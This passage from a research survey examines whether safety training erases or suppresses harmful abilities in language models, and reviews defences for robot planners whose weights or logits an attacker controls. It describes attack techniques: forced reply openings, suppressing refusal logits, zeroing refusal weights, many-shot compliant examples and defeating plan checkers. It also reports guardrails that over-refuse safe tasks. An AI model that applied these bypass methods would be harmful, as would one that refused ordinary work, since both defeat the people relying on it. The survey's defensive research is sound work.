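The safety training was also very light. It used 64 examples per weight update, while the harmful training used 4, so one pass through 1,000 examples gave about 16 updates for safety and 250 for harm. Longer safety training might have closed the gap. The later harmful examples seem to have come from the same set as the earlier ones, so the exposed copy may also have been relearning familiar replies. A third copy, first trained on 1,000 harmless examples, would help test whether extra training of any kind makes a model easier to change.

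Yang and colleagues also looked inside the models for traces of earlier harmful training. As a model writes its reply, their probe translates the activations at each layer into a list of the 20 highest-ranked words. A second language model, which was not given the first model's history, identified the words that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. On average, the copies with earlier harmful training had one extra such word in every 9 to 15 lists.

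The compliance gap is better evidence that something survived than are the words the probe picked up. In one example, the probe picked up "phishing" while a model refused a request, and the same word appeared in the model's answer after 200 harmful examples. But the researchers chose such examples partly because the words matched. The judge saw only the request and the word, so it couldn't tell whether the model was recognising a danger or preparing to help. In the smallest model, the difference between the two copies disappeared when the researchers used the simpler logit lens.

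### Harmfulness before and after alignment

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several models both before and after alignment, which the VulMine experiments did not do. They forced the opening of each reply and scored the rest from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues' judge. They also tried to remove refusal altogether from the aligned versions by setting the weights most responsible for it to zero.

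| Model | Pretrained, forced opening | Aligned, forced opening | Aligned, forced opening and refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The last column is higher than the first for three of the four models and only slightly lower for the fourth. It should be well below the first if alignment had erased much of what these models could do. This is probably the most direct support for the survey's claim that alignment suppresses harmful behaviour without erasing it, though the researchers were mainly studying something else.

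The comparison is imperfect, partly because a StrongREJECT score doesn't measure whether the instructions would work. Aligned models have also been trained to answer questions clearly, which could hide some loss of harmful knowledge. In addition, the researchers tuned the removal of refusal to make the replies as harmful as possible, but gave the pretrained models only the forced opening.

OLMo 3 is useful because its developers published checkpoints from successive stages of training. With only a forced opening, its score was 0.59 after supervised training, 0.28 after DPO and 0.45 after the final reinforcement learning stage. With refusal removed as well, the scores were 0.60, 0.64 and 0.62. DPO made the model much better at resisting a forced opening but hardly changed what it could write once refusal was removed.

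### A small set of weights for harmful replies

Orgad and colleagues' main aim was to find out which weights a model needs to produce harmful replies. They collected harmful replies from jailbroken copies of each model and gave every weight *W* a score:

score = *W* · ∂*L*/∂*W*

*L* is the loss, which is high when the model gives the harmful reply a low probability. The derivative estimates how the loss responds to a small change in the weight. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −*W*, so the loss changes by roughly minus the score. Removing a weight with a strongly negative score therefore raises the loss, which makes the harmful reply less likely. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that were important for ordinary tasks.

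This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. With a forced opening and refusal removed, harmfulness fell by 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 95% for Qwen2.5 14B and 91% for Qwen2.5 32B, while scores on a test of general knowledge fell by no more than 5 percentage points. The models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer.

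Two further checks suggest that these weights are linked to harm in particular. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect. Weights that the researchers identified from requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and physical harm, so different kinds of harmful reply seem to depend on some of the same weights.

The side effects were larger than the general-knowledge scores suggest. After the training, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. A planner with a similar problem might refuse to fetch a knife for someone making a sandwich.

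### How alignment changes the mechanism

Zeroing the weights tied to harmful replies worked much less well on some models with little or no safety training. The difference is clearest across the OLMo checkpoints. With refusal removed and a loss of up to 10 percentage points on general knowledge, zeroing these weights reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after supervised training, 94.1% after DPO and 95.6% after reinforcement learning. The reduction was only 39.7% for Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit safety training.

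Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment concentrates the production of harmful replies in a smaller, more separate set of weights. Refusal alone can't explain the OLMo result, because the researchers had disabled it.

The pretrained Qwen models are the main evidence against this explanation. With a forced opening, removing the relevant weights cut harmfulness by about 93% in both sizes, nearly as much as in the aligned versions. Orgad and colleagues point out that the pretrained Qwen models already refused some requests, so their pretraining text may have included safety examples. That is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results. Each later OLMo checkpoint has also had more training overall, so safety training is not the only difference between the checkpoints. Orgad and colleagues say a controlled study is needed.

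The result also depends on model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the researchers could not separate harmful replies from ordinary abilities in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They could at 7 billion, but doing so significantly weakened other abilities. The separation was cleanest at 14 and 32 billion. The small models that fit on a robot may therefore be the hardest to treat this way.

This may also help reconcile the results with those from GPT-2, where the toxic vectors barely changed. GPT-2 Medium is a much smaller model, and it learned to avoid rude words, not to refuse dangerous requests. Small changes to many weights can also alter how a network works, even if no single weight changes much.

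### Losing the ability to write a harmful reply

A model can lose the ability to produce harmful replies and still identify harmful requests and explain why they are dangerous. After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights responsible for harmful replies, the models could mostly do both. The researchers had to force the start of each answer, because otherwise the models tended to refuse even to discuss the subject.

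The training also made the models worse in some ways. On a 5-point scale, the quality of their explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5 14B. The share of harmless requests that Llama wrongly called harmful rose from 2% to 32%. These losses were small compared with the drop in harmful replies.

Fine-tuning on only 30 harmful examples restored much of the missing ability, although the replies tended to be less useful to an attacker than those of an unpruned model after the same training. Some had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but nothing that anyone could act on. An automatic judge often gave these replies nearly the same score as complete ones, so the researchers used a second judge that assessed usefulness specifically.

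The pruned Llama didn't always need retraining to behave harmfully. The researchers added invented conversations to its prompt in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. With 256 of these, the pruned Llama scored 0.24, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary version. With 16, the pruned version scored slightly higher than the ordinary one. The two pruned Qwen models resisted this much better and never scored above 0.05.

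By the definition based on effort, removing these weights did not erase the harmful prior, but it did more than simply suppress it. Disabling refusal in an ordinary aligned model produces harmful answers straight away. Doing the same to a pruned model often produces gibberish, and getting harmful answers then takes further work.

In these models, the knowledge behind a harmful answer, the ability to recognise harm and the mechanism that generates the answer seem to be partly separate, so a choice between suppressing and erasing a harmful prior is too coarse. Alignment can rearrange the mechanism, and a later intervention can damage it, without either removing the knowledge.

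The effort needed to restore a behaviour also varies. It might take one forced word, 30 examples or as much training as a model that never learned it would need. If an aligned model's harmful replies return when refusal is disabled, its alignment is closer to suppression than erasure, even if its weights have been reorganised. The reorganisation matters mostly because it may make harmful replies easier for developers to remove later without ruining the rest of the model.

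### A perfect imitation of not knowing

Unlearning usually means training a finished model to give different outputs. At best, the model's outputs would then match those of a model that never had the unwanted ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* whether even this would be enough to erase the ability.

Researchers trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second one on the English text alone. To remove the first model's ability in Korean, they fine-tuned it to match the second model's next-token probabilities on both languages, until the two models' probabilities were almost identical. The first model then behaved as if it had never been trained on Korean.

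Then they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The model that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the one that had never known it. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where multiplication and division were the unwanted abilities and addition and subtraction were the ones to keep.

This test is stricter than Kaleem's with models of invented people, where unusually low probabilities revealed the suppressed facts. Here the probabilities matched too, yet the old ability was still easy to recover. The same could be true of an aligned model, since preference training also works on outputs.

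As a control, Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a network with random weights to copy the English-only model in the same way. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, so the imitation itself did not make relearning fast. The cause must have been something left in the weights of the model that had known Korean.

### Copying the outputs into a new network

That control suggests that distillation could remove what unlearning leaves behind. Distillation means training one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher has unlearned an ability and the student starts from random weights, the student should learn the teacher's other abilities without inheriting what is still hidden in the teacher's weights.

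Lee, Foote and colleagues tested distillation after three unlearning methods. One trains the model to do badly on the unwanted material. Another pushes its predictions on that material towards giving every token the same probability. The third scrambles its internal activations when it reads the material. Without distillation, brief retraining restored the lost ability for all three methods. After distillation, relearning was much slower for all three, and in some cases nearly as slow as for a model that had never seen the unwanted material.

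A student's performance is limited by its teacher's. The weakest result came from the scrambling method in the arithmetic experiment. The teacher trained with that method got 62% of additions and subtractions right and still answered 6.8% of multiplications and divisions correctly. The teacher trained towards equal probabilities got 80% of additions and subtractions right and 1.3% of multiplications and divisions.

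Information about a forbidden answer may also leak more subtly. If a teacher model gives that answer an unusually low probability, as Kaleem's suppressed models did, a student that copies all the teacher's probabilities could copy this clue too. Training the teacher towards equal probabilities should reduce the risk, because the forbidden answer would no longer stand out.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tested a cheaper version. They damage the teacher's weights by mixing in random noise and then repair the damaged copy by distillation:

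θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβ*N*

*N* is the noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old network the noise replaces, from none at 0 to almost all as α approaches 1. More damage makes the unwanted ability harder to recover, but the network then takes more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

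This is the best evidence that training can erase an ability from a model that once had it. It satisfies the definition based on effort, at least for the retraining that the researchers tried. They tried several learning rates and counted the most successful one at each point, which fairly represents a determined attacker. But the retraining lasted only 500 steps, and the main experiments used tiny models with cleanly separated abilities. The researchers report that their method also made unlearning more robust on a more realistic test, WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

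Erasure in this sense doesn't make a model immune, since anyone with enough Korean text can still teach it Korean.

### Leaving the material out

The English-only model in these experiments is an example of data filtering, in which developers remove unwanted material before pretraining. Filtering erases nothing, because the model never learns the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues used filtering as the standard for judging the other methods, and distillation at its best came close to that standard but did not clearly beat it.

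Filtering was easy in their experiment because the unwanted text was in a different language. With ordinary pretraining data, developers would have to examine an enormous amount of text and decide what counts as harmful, which Lee, Foote and colleagues consider impractical. Their less demanding method avoids most of that work because it needs only a small labelled sample of what the model should forget.

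Filtering also doesn't teach a model to refuse, so developers would still need to train the model for safety. A planner that had never read about a poison couldn't suggest it, but it might still carry out an instruction from someone who names the bottle and describes each step.

### What this could mean for a planner

None of these four studies tested a robot planner or a VLA. Their evidence applies best to specialised knowledge, such as which cleaning product gives off a poisonous gas. A developer could make a large model unlearn these facts, then distil it into the smaller model that runs on the robot. Lee, Foote and colleagues note that many developers already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, so the extra step might not cost much.

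Harmful plans that combine ordinary skills are harder to erase. The arithmetic experiment gives a small reason for hope, because it shows that a model with the parts of an ability can't always relearn the whole easily. Multiplication can be done by repeated addition, yet models that could add were slow to relearn multiplication after distillation.

A planner may be a harder case, though. It writes its steps one after another, so it can build a harmful plan from steps it already knows, without learning a new kind of calculation. Researchers could test this by making a planner unlearn plans that injure people, distilling it into a new network and measuring how many examples that network needs before it plans such injuries again. They would have to compare it with a planner never trained on those plans, and check that both could still plan harmless tasks such as slicing bread.

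## What still protects a planner when the attacker holds the model?

Most of the remaining protection is outside the model, in systems the attacker would also have to break into. A separate program can check each plan before the robot moves, and separate hardware can limit the robot's force and speed. Training can make a model harder to attack through its logits, but anyone who holds the weights can retrain it. Researchers have tested plan checkers on many harmful plans, but apparently not on plans from a planner whose weights or logits an attacker had changed.

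| Defence | What the attacker must also control | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to deflect harmful requests | The weights, if the attack only changes logits | Changed logits, on chat models |
| Steering the activations at run time | Nothing beyond the software that generates the text | Deceptive prompts, on models that robots could use |
| Checking the plan | The checker, its rules or its description of the room | Plans from deceived planners, and plans with harmful steps added by researchers |
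| Signed files and verified start-up | The signing keys or the hardware that does the checking | Apparently none |
| Limits on force and speed | The separate safety hardware | Apparently none |

### Training a model to change the subject

An attacker can block the stock phrases of a refusal, so *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) trains models to respond to such an attack without refusing. If someone asks how to steal from a museum and forces the reply to open agreeably, the trained model instead explains how museums protect their collections.

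The researchers started with 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o turn each into a harmless question on the same topic. They combined each request with 34 agreeable openings. For every combination they produced two replies with the same opening, one that answered the harmless question and one that answered the harmful request. The model can therefore learn to prefer the harmless reply only from what follows the opening, which is where ordinary refusal training has little effect. The training minimises

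−log σ(β [log π(*y*⁺) − log π(*y*⁻)]) − λ log π(*y*⁺)

Here *y*⁺ is the harmless reply, *y*⁻ is the harmful one, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term falls as the model favours the harmless reply more strongly over the harmful one. The second term falls as the harmless reply's own probability rises, and λ sets this term's weight.

Rachidy and colleagues then attacked the models by forcing each reply to open agreeably and lowering the logits of refusal words throughout. On AdvBench, deflection training cut the attack success rate from 89.3% to 8.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 94.7% to 13.1% for Mistral 7B and from 92.6% to 34.9% for Llama 2 7B. Qi and colleagues' deeper refusal training lowered Llama 2's rate only to 59.4%, probably because this attack also blocks refusals later in the reply.

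The training method mattered a great deal. With DPO on the same examples, the attack still succeeded against Llama 3.2 in 72.6% of cases. This may be because DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between the two replies, which can widen even as both become less likely.

The models seem to lose little usefulness. Their scores on four tests of general ability mostly changed by only a few percentage points, but each test had only 100 questions. The evaluation did not measure how often the models deflect harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to sharpen a knife.

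The attack's opening closely resembled those used in training, so the defence may work less well against different openings. Rachidy and colleagues also did not try to retrain the defended models. Their method does not remove harmful knowledge, so it still only suppresses harmful behaviour, though in a way that is harder to undo through the logits.

No one seems to have tried deflection on a robot planner, but it could suit one. A planner told to throw a glass at a visitor could plan to put the glass on the table instead. That plan uses ordinary action names, so a grammar that leaves no room for a refusal would still allow it. But an attacker who forced the name of each action could override the harmless plan.

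### Steering the model while it runs

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Enhancement Engineering*, designed their defence, CEE, for robots. They gave a model harmful tasks covering 32 safety concepts in seven languages and recorded the typical pattern of activations for each concept. Together, these patterns define a small region of the model's activation space. While the model writes, CEE splits its activations *h* into a part inside that region, *h*∥, and a part outside it, *h*⊥, and replaces them with

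*h*′ = *h*⊥ + ‖*h*∥‖ · *ĥ*

where *ĥ* has length 1 and points partway between the current direction of *h*∥ and a safer one. CEE therefore turns the safety-related part without changing its size, and leaves the rest alone. It does this mostly at the first few tokens, where a small change has the greatest effect on the reply.

The table covers three models that take both images and text. The attack success rates come from SafeAgentBench, a collection of hazardous household tasks, and MMLU measures general knowledge.

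| Model | Attack success, without CEE | Attack success, with CEE | MMLU, without CEE | MMLU, with CEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 60.0% | 23.8% | 63.2% | 57.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 94.3% | 6.7% | 63.5% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 66.7% | 13.3% | 67.3% | 23.5% |

MMLU questions have four options, so with CEE two of the three models did no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues describe the effect on general ability as limited, but the only example they give in the text is Llama's much smaller loss. They also report little change in how well the models completed tasks in simulated rooms, but this is hard to interpret because they give only the changes, not the original success rates.

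Some of the apparent safety may come from damage to the models. On a separate set of harmful prompts, people rated Qwen2-VL's replies on a scale where 5 is a clear refusal, 3 an invalid reply and 1 full compliance. With CEE, the average rating fell from 3.94 to 3.17, even though the attack success rate also fell. In another test, about 17% of the replies were garbled.

All of these attacks used prompts. CEE runs as a step in the model's inference software, so an attacker who can change the logits there can also switch off the steering. It may help against people who can only talk to the robot, but not against someone who controls inference.

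### Turning rules into constraints on plans

A checker outside the model reads the finished plan, so it can work the same way whether the harm came from changed logits, retrained weights or a trigger word. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) built one called RoboGuard. A second language model, which they trust, receives general safety rules, a list of the robot's functions and a map of its surroundings. It does not receive the user's instruction, so a deceptive instruction cannot mislead it directly.

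This model translates the rules into linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. For a room with a person and a doorway, it wrote constraints equivalent to these:

- G ¬goto(person): never go to the person;
- G (goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway)): after going to the doorway, do something else eventually.

G means "always", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". Conventional software combines the constraints and checks the plan against them one action at a time. The robot carries out the plan if it satisfies every constraint; otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that does.

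The guarantee holds for any plan, even one from a planner whose logits an attacker controls, but it covers only the constraints as written. In the doorway example, the trusted model's stated reason was that the robot must leave immediately, but the formula sets no time limit.

In its developers' tests, RoboGuard cut the success rate of the prompt attack RoboPAIR in causing unsafe behaviour from 92.3% to 2.3% in simulation. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks in both settings. This protection depends heavily on the quality of the constraints. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the trusted model from reasoning before it wrote them, the failure rate in one set of simulations rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

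An attacker who already controls the planner would still have to corrupt the trusted model, the map or the checking software to defeat RoboGuard. The trusted model may not be fully separate from the planner. Both were GPT-4o in these tests, and a builder who used one compromised download for both jobs could end up with both compromised. The map also depends on the robot's sensors, and RoboGuard can't write a constraint about a person who is missing from the map.

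### Medicine in a cardboard box

In *PROTEA*, presented at the robotics conference IROS 2026, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) look for harm spread across innocent-looking steps. For example, a robot might put a medicine container in a box and later throw the box away. Throwing away a box may be harmless if nobody has put medicine in it, as Popular Science explains in its report on the work.

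PROTEA first filters out objects unrelated to the plan. A trusted language model then judges each action given the earlier actions and the current state of the room. If the action seems harmful, the robot stops. Otherwise, another call to a language model updates the record of the room, for example to note that the medicine is now in the box.

The team, which includes some of the researchers behind the trigger-word attack MuTRAP, tested PROTEA by inserting harmful steps into harmless household plans, some in a row and others scattered. The table compares PROTEA with a simpler method in which the same model judges the whole plan at once.

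| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Correct alarms, whole plan | Correct alarms, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok 3 mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With these judges, checking every step caught no more harmful plans than judging the whole plan at once, and it raised more false alarms. The models sometimes flagged a robot for merely approaching a bin. PROTEA helped three other judges much more. One of them, Phi-4, caught only 50.7% of harmful plans when it judged each plan as a whole.

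This test is probably the closest to a compromised planner, because the researchers chose the harmful steps themselves and didn't have to persuade a planner to write them. But they did not connect PROTEA to a planner under attack. Their robot demonstration shows that an arm can carry out the harmful plan and throw the medicine away, but it doesn't show that PROTEA can stop it.

### Planning one rule at a time

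A checker that rejects a whole plan also rejects its useful parts. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, October 2026) introduces RuleGraph to address this. Given an instruction to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open, RuleGraph moves the mitt and leaves the oven off.

It first turns six general principles into rules for the particular room, without seeing the instruction. It then splits the instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones and sets a goal from the rest. For each relevant rule, it writes a separate plan that reaches the goal without breaking that rule. It then merges the plans in pairs until one remains, which takes three rounds for eight rules, and checks each merged plan against all the rules it has to satisfy.

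On 97 long instructions, most of which mixed harmful and legitimate tasks, RuleGraph produced no harmful plans and handled 83.5% of the instructions correctly. RoboGuard let through 9.3% of the attacks and handled 16.5% of the instructions correctly. RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a separate set of safe tasks. With only 97 attempts, its true rate of harmful plans could still be as high as about 3%.

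The comparison may be unfair to RoboGuard. In one case, its trusted model generated a constraint requiring the robot to leave a carbon monoxide detector in a closet, which was the attacker's aim. The model probably could not have generated that constraint without the instruction in its input, so Taheri and colleagues may have run RoboGuard differently from how its designers did.

Attackers can also tailor their attacks to a checker. When they could see the checker's internal decisions, RoboGuard's failure rate on a shared benchmark rose from 5.7% to 10%, while RuleGraph's stayed at zero.

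RuleGraph's resistance to prompt-based attacks might not carry over to a compromised model. In each test, all its language-model parts ran on the same model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, so an attacker who controlled that model would control both the planning and the judging. A conventional simulator would still reject impossible actions, such as picking something up with full hands, but it doesn't check for harm. Running the judges on a separate, trusted model should help, though the researchers did not test this.

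### Missed attacks, blocked tasks and delay

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared six guardrails on the same simulated household robot. The tests used 300 harmful instructions, each with five kinds of prompt attack, and 300 safe ones. The table shows results for four of the guardrails with GPT-4o as the planner. "Attacks missed" is the share of attacks in which the guardrail never intervened. "Harm done" is lower because some of the attacks it missed still failed in the simulator.

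| Guardrail | What it checks | Attacks missed | Harm done | Safe tasks blocked | Safe tasks completed | Time compared with no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 47.7% | – | 64.8% | 1.0 |
| AgentSpec | Each action, against fixed rules | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | 1.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The plan | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% | About 1 |
| EMBGuard | The plan | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% | About 1 |
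| RoboSafe | Each action, using a language model | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 4.45 |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm but blocked nine in ten safe tasks, which makes it unusable in its tested form. Its checks also averaged 22.8 seconds per task, compared with less than a second for Llama Guard or EMBGuard. Those two guardrails missed more attacks when they were given the camera image as well as the text, perhaps because most of the image showed harmless household objects.

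RoboGuard missed 82.1% of attacks, a much worse result than in its developers' tests. Harm still fell by 24 percentage points, to 23.9%, but RoboGuard's interventions can't fully explain that drop because it intervened in only about 18% of attacks. It also made tasks take 2.77 times as long.

The attackers in this benchmark had no access to the planner's internals, so its rankings may not hold for white-box attacks. A guardrail called MADRA came second to RoboSafe at preventing harm, missing 22.1% of attacks, but it checks only the instruction. If an attacker has changed the planner's logits or planted a trigger, the instruction can be a harmless request for a sliced apple. MADRA would then find nothing to block, while a guardrail that checks the plan or the actions might still catch the attack. Wang and colleagues rank Llama Guard highest overall, in a version that also checks only the instruction.

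### Signed weights and verified start-up

Integrity checks try to keep the attacker from changing the model. A developer can compute a short fingerprint of the model's file and sign it with a secret key. Before loading the model, the robot computes the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature, which will no longer match if anyone has altered a weight. Verified start-up applies the same idea to software. A small program stored in hardware checks the operating system, which checks the software that runs the model. The robot needs both checks, because an attack on the logits leaves the model's file unchanged.

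A signature proves only that a file has not changed since someone signed it. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) distinguish attacks on a running robot from backdoors planted during training, and a valid signature would offer no protection against a backdoor planted before signing. The signature also has to cover everything the planner loads, since a trigger like MuTRAP's sits outside the model's weights. Verified start-up may miss changes that an intruder later makes in memory.

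The encryption keys for a robot's firmware also need protection. *Defending the Robotic Brain*, a blog post by the security company VicOne, describes a weakness in how one robot protects its firmware packages. An attacker who obtained the keys could make a malicious update look genuine and silently replace the robot's model. The robot's owner is even harder to keep out, because an owner who can install other software may be able to remove the checks.

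### Limits on force and speed

A separate safety controller can measure a robot's speed and the force on its joints, and cut the power when either exceeds a limit. It doesn't read the plan, so the limits apply even when the planner is compromised. They can make collisions much less dangerous, since halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. The controller has to be independent of the computer that runs the planner, or an attacker who broke into that computer could raise the limits.

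Software can impose similar limits. Taheri and colleagues describe a filter for VLAs that represents the gripper and nearby obstacles as simple rounded shapes and corrects a movement only when a collision is about to happen. Such a filter can work without a written plan, but an attacker who controls the robot's computer might be able to switch it off.

Popular Science reports that NVIDIA is developing chips that could interpret a humanoid's surroundings and signal it to stop in unsafe conditions. These chips could extend protection beyond limits on force and speed, but they would have to recognise danger correctly, as a plan checker must.

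Limits on force and speed do little to prevent harm that a robot can do slowly and gently, such as pouring bleach into a cup or throwing away someone's medicine. A knife can injure someone even at low speed, and a force limit strict enough to prevent that would probably also stop the robot from slicing bread.
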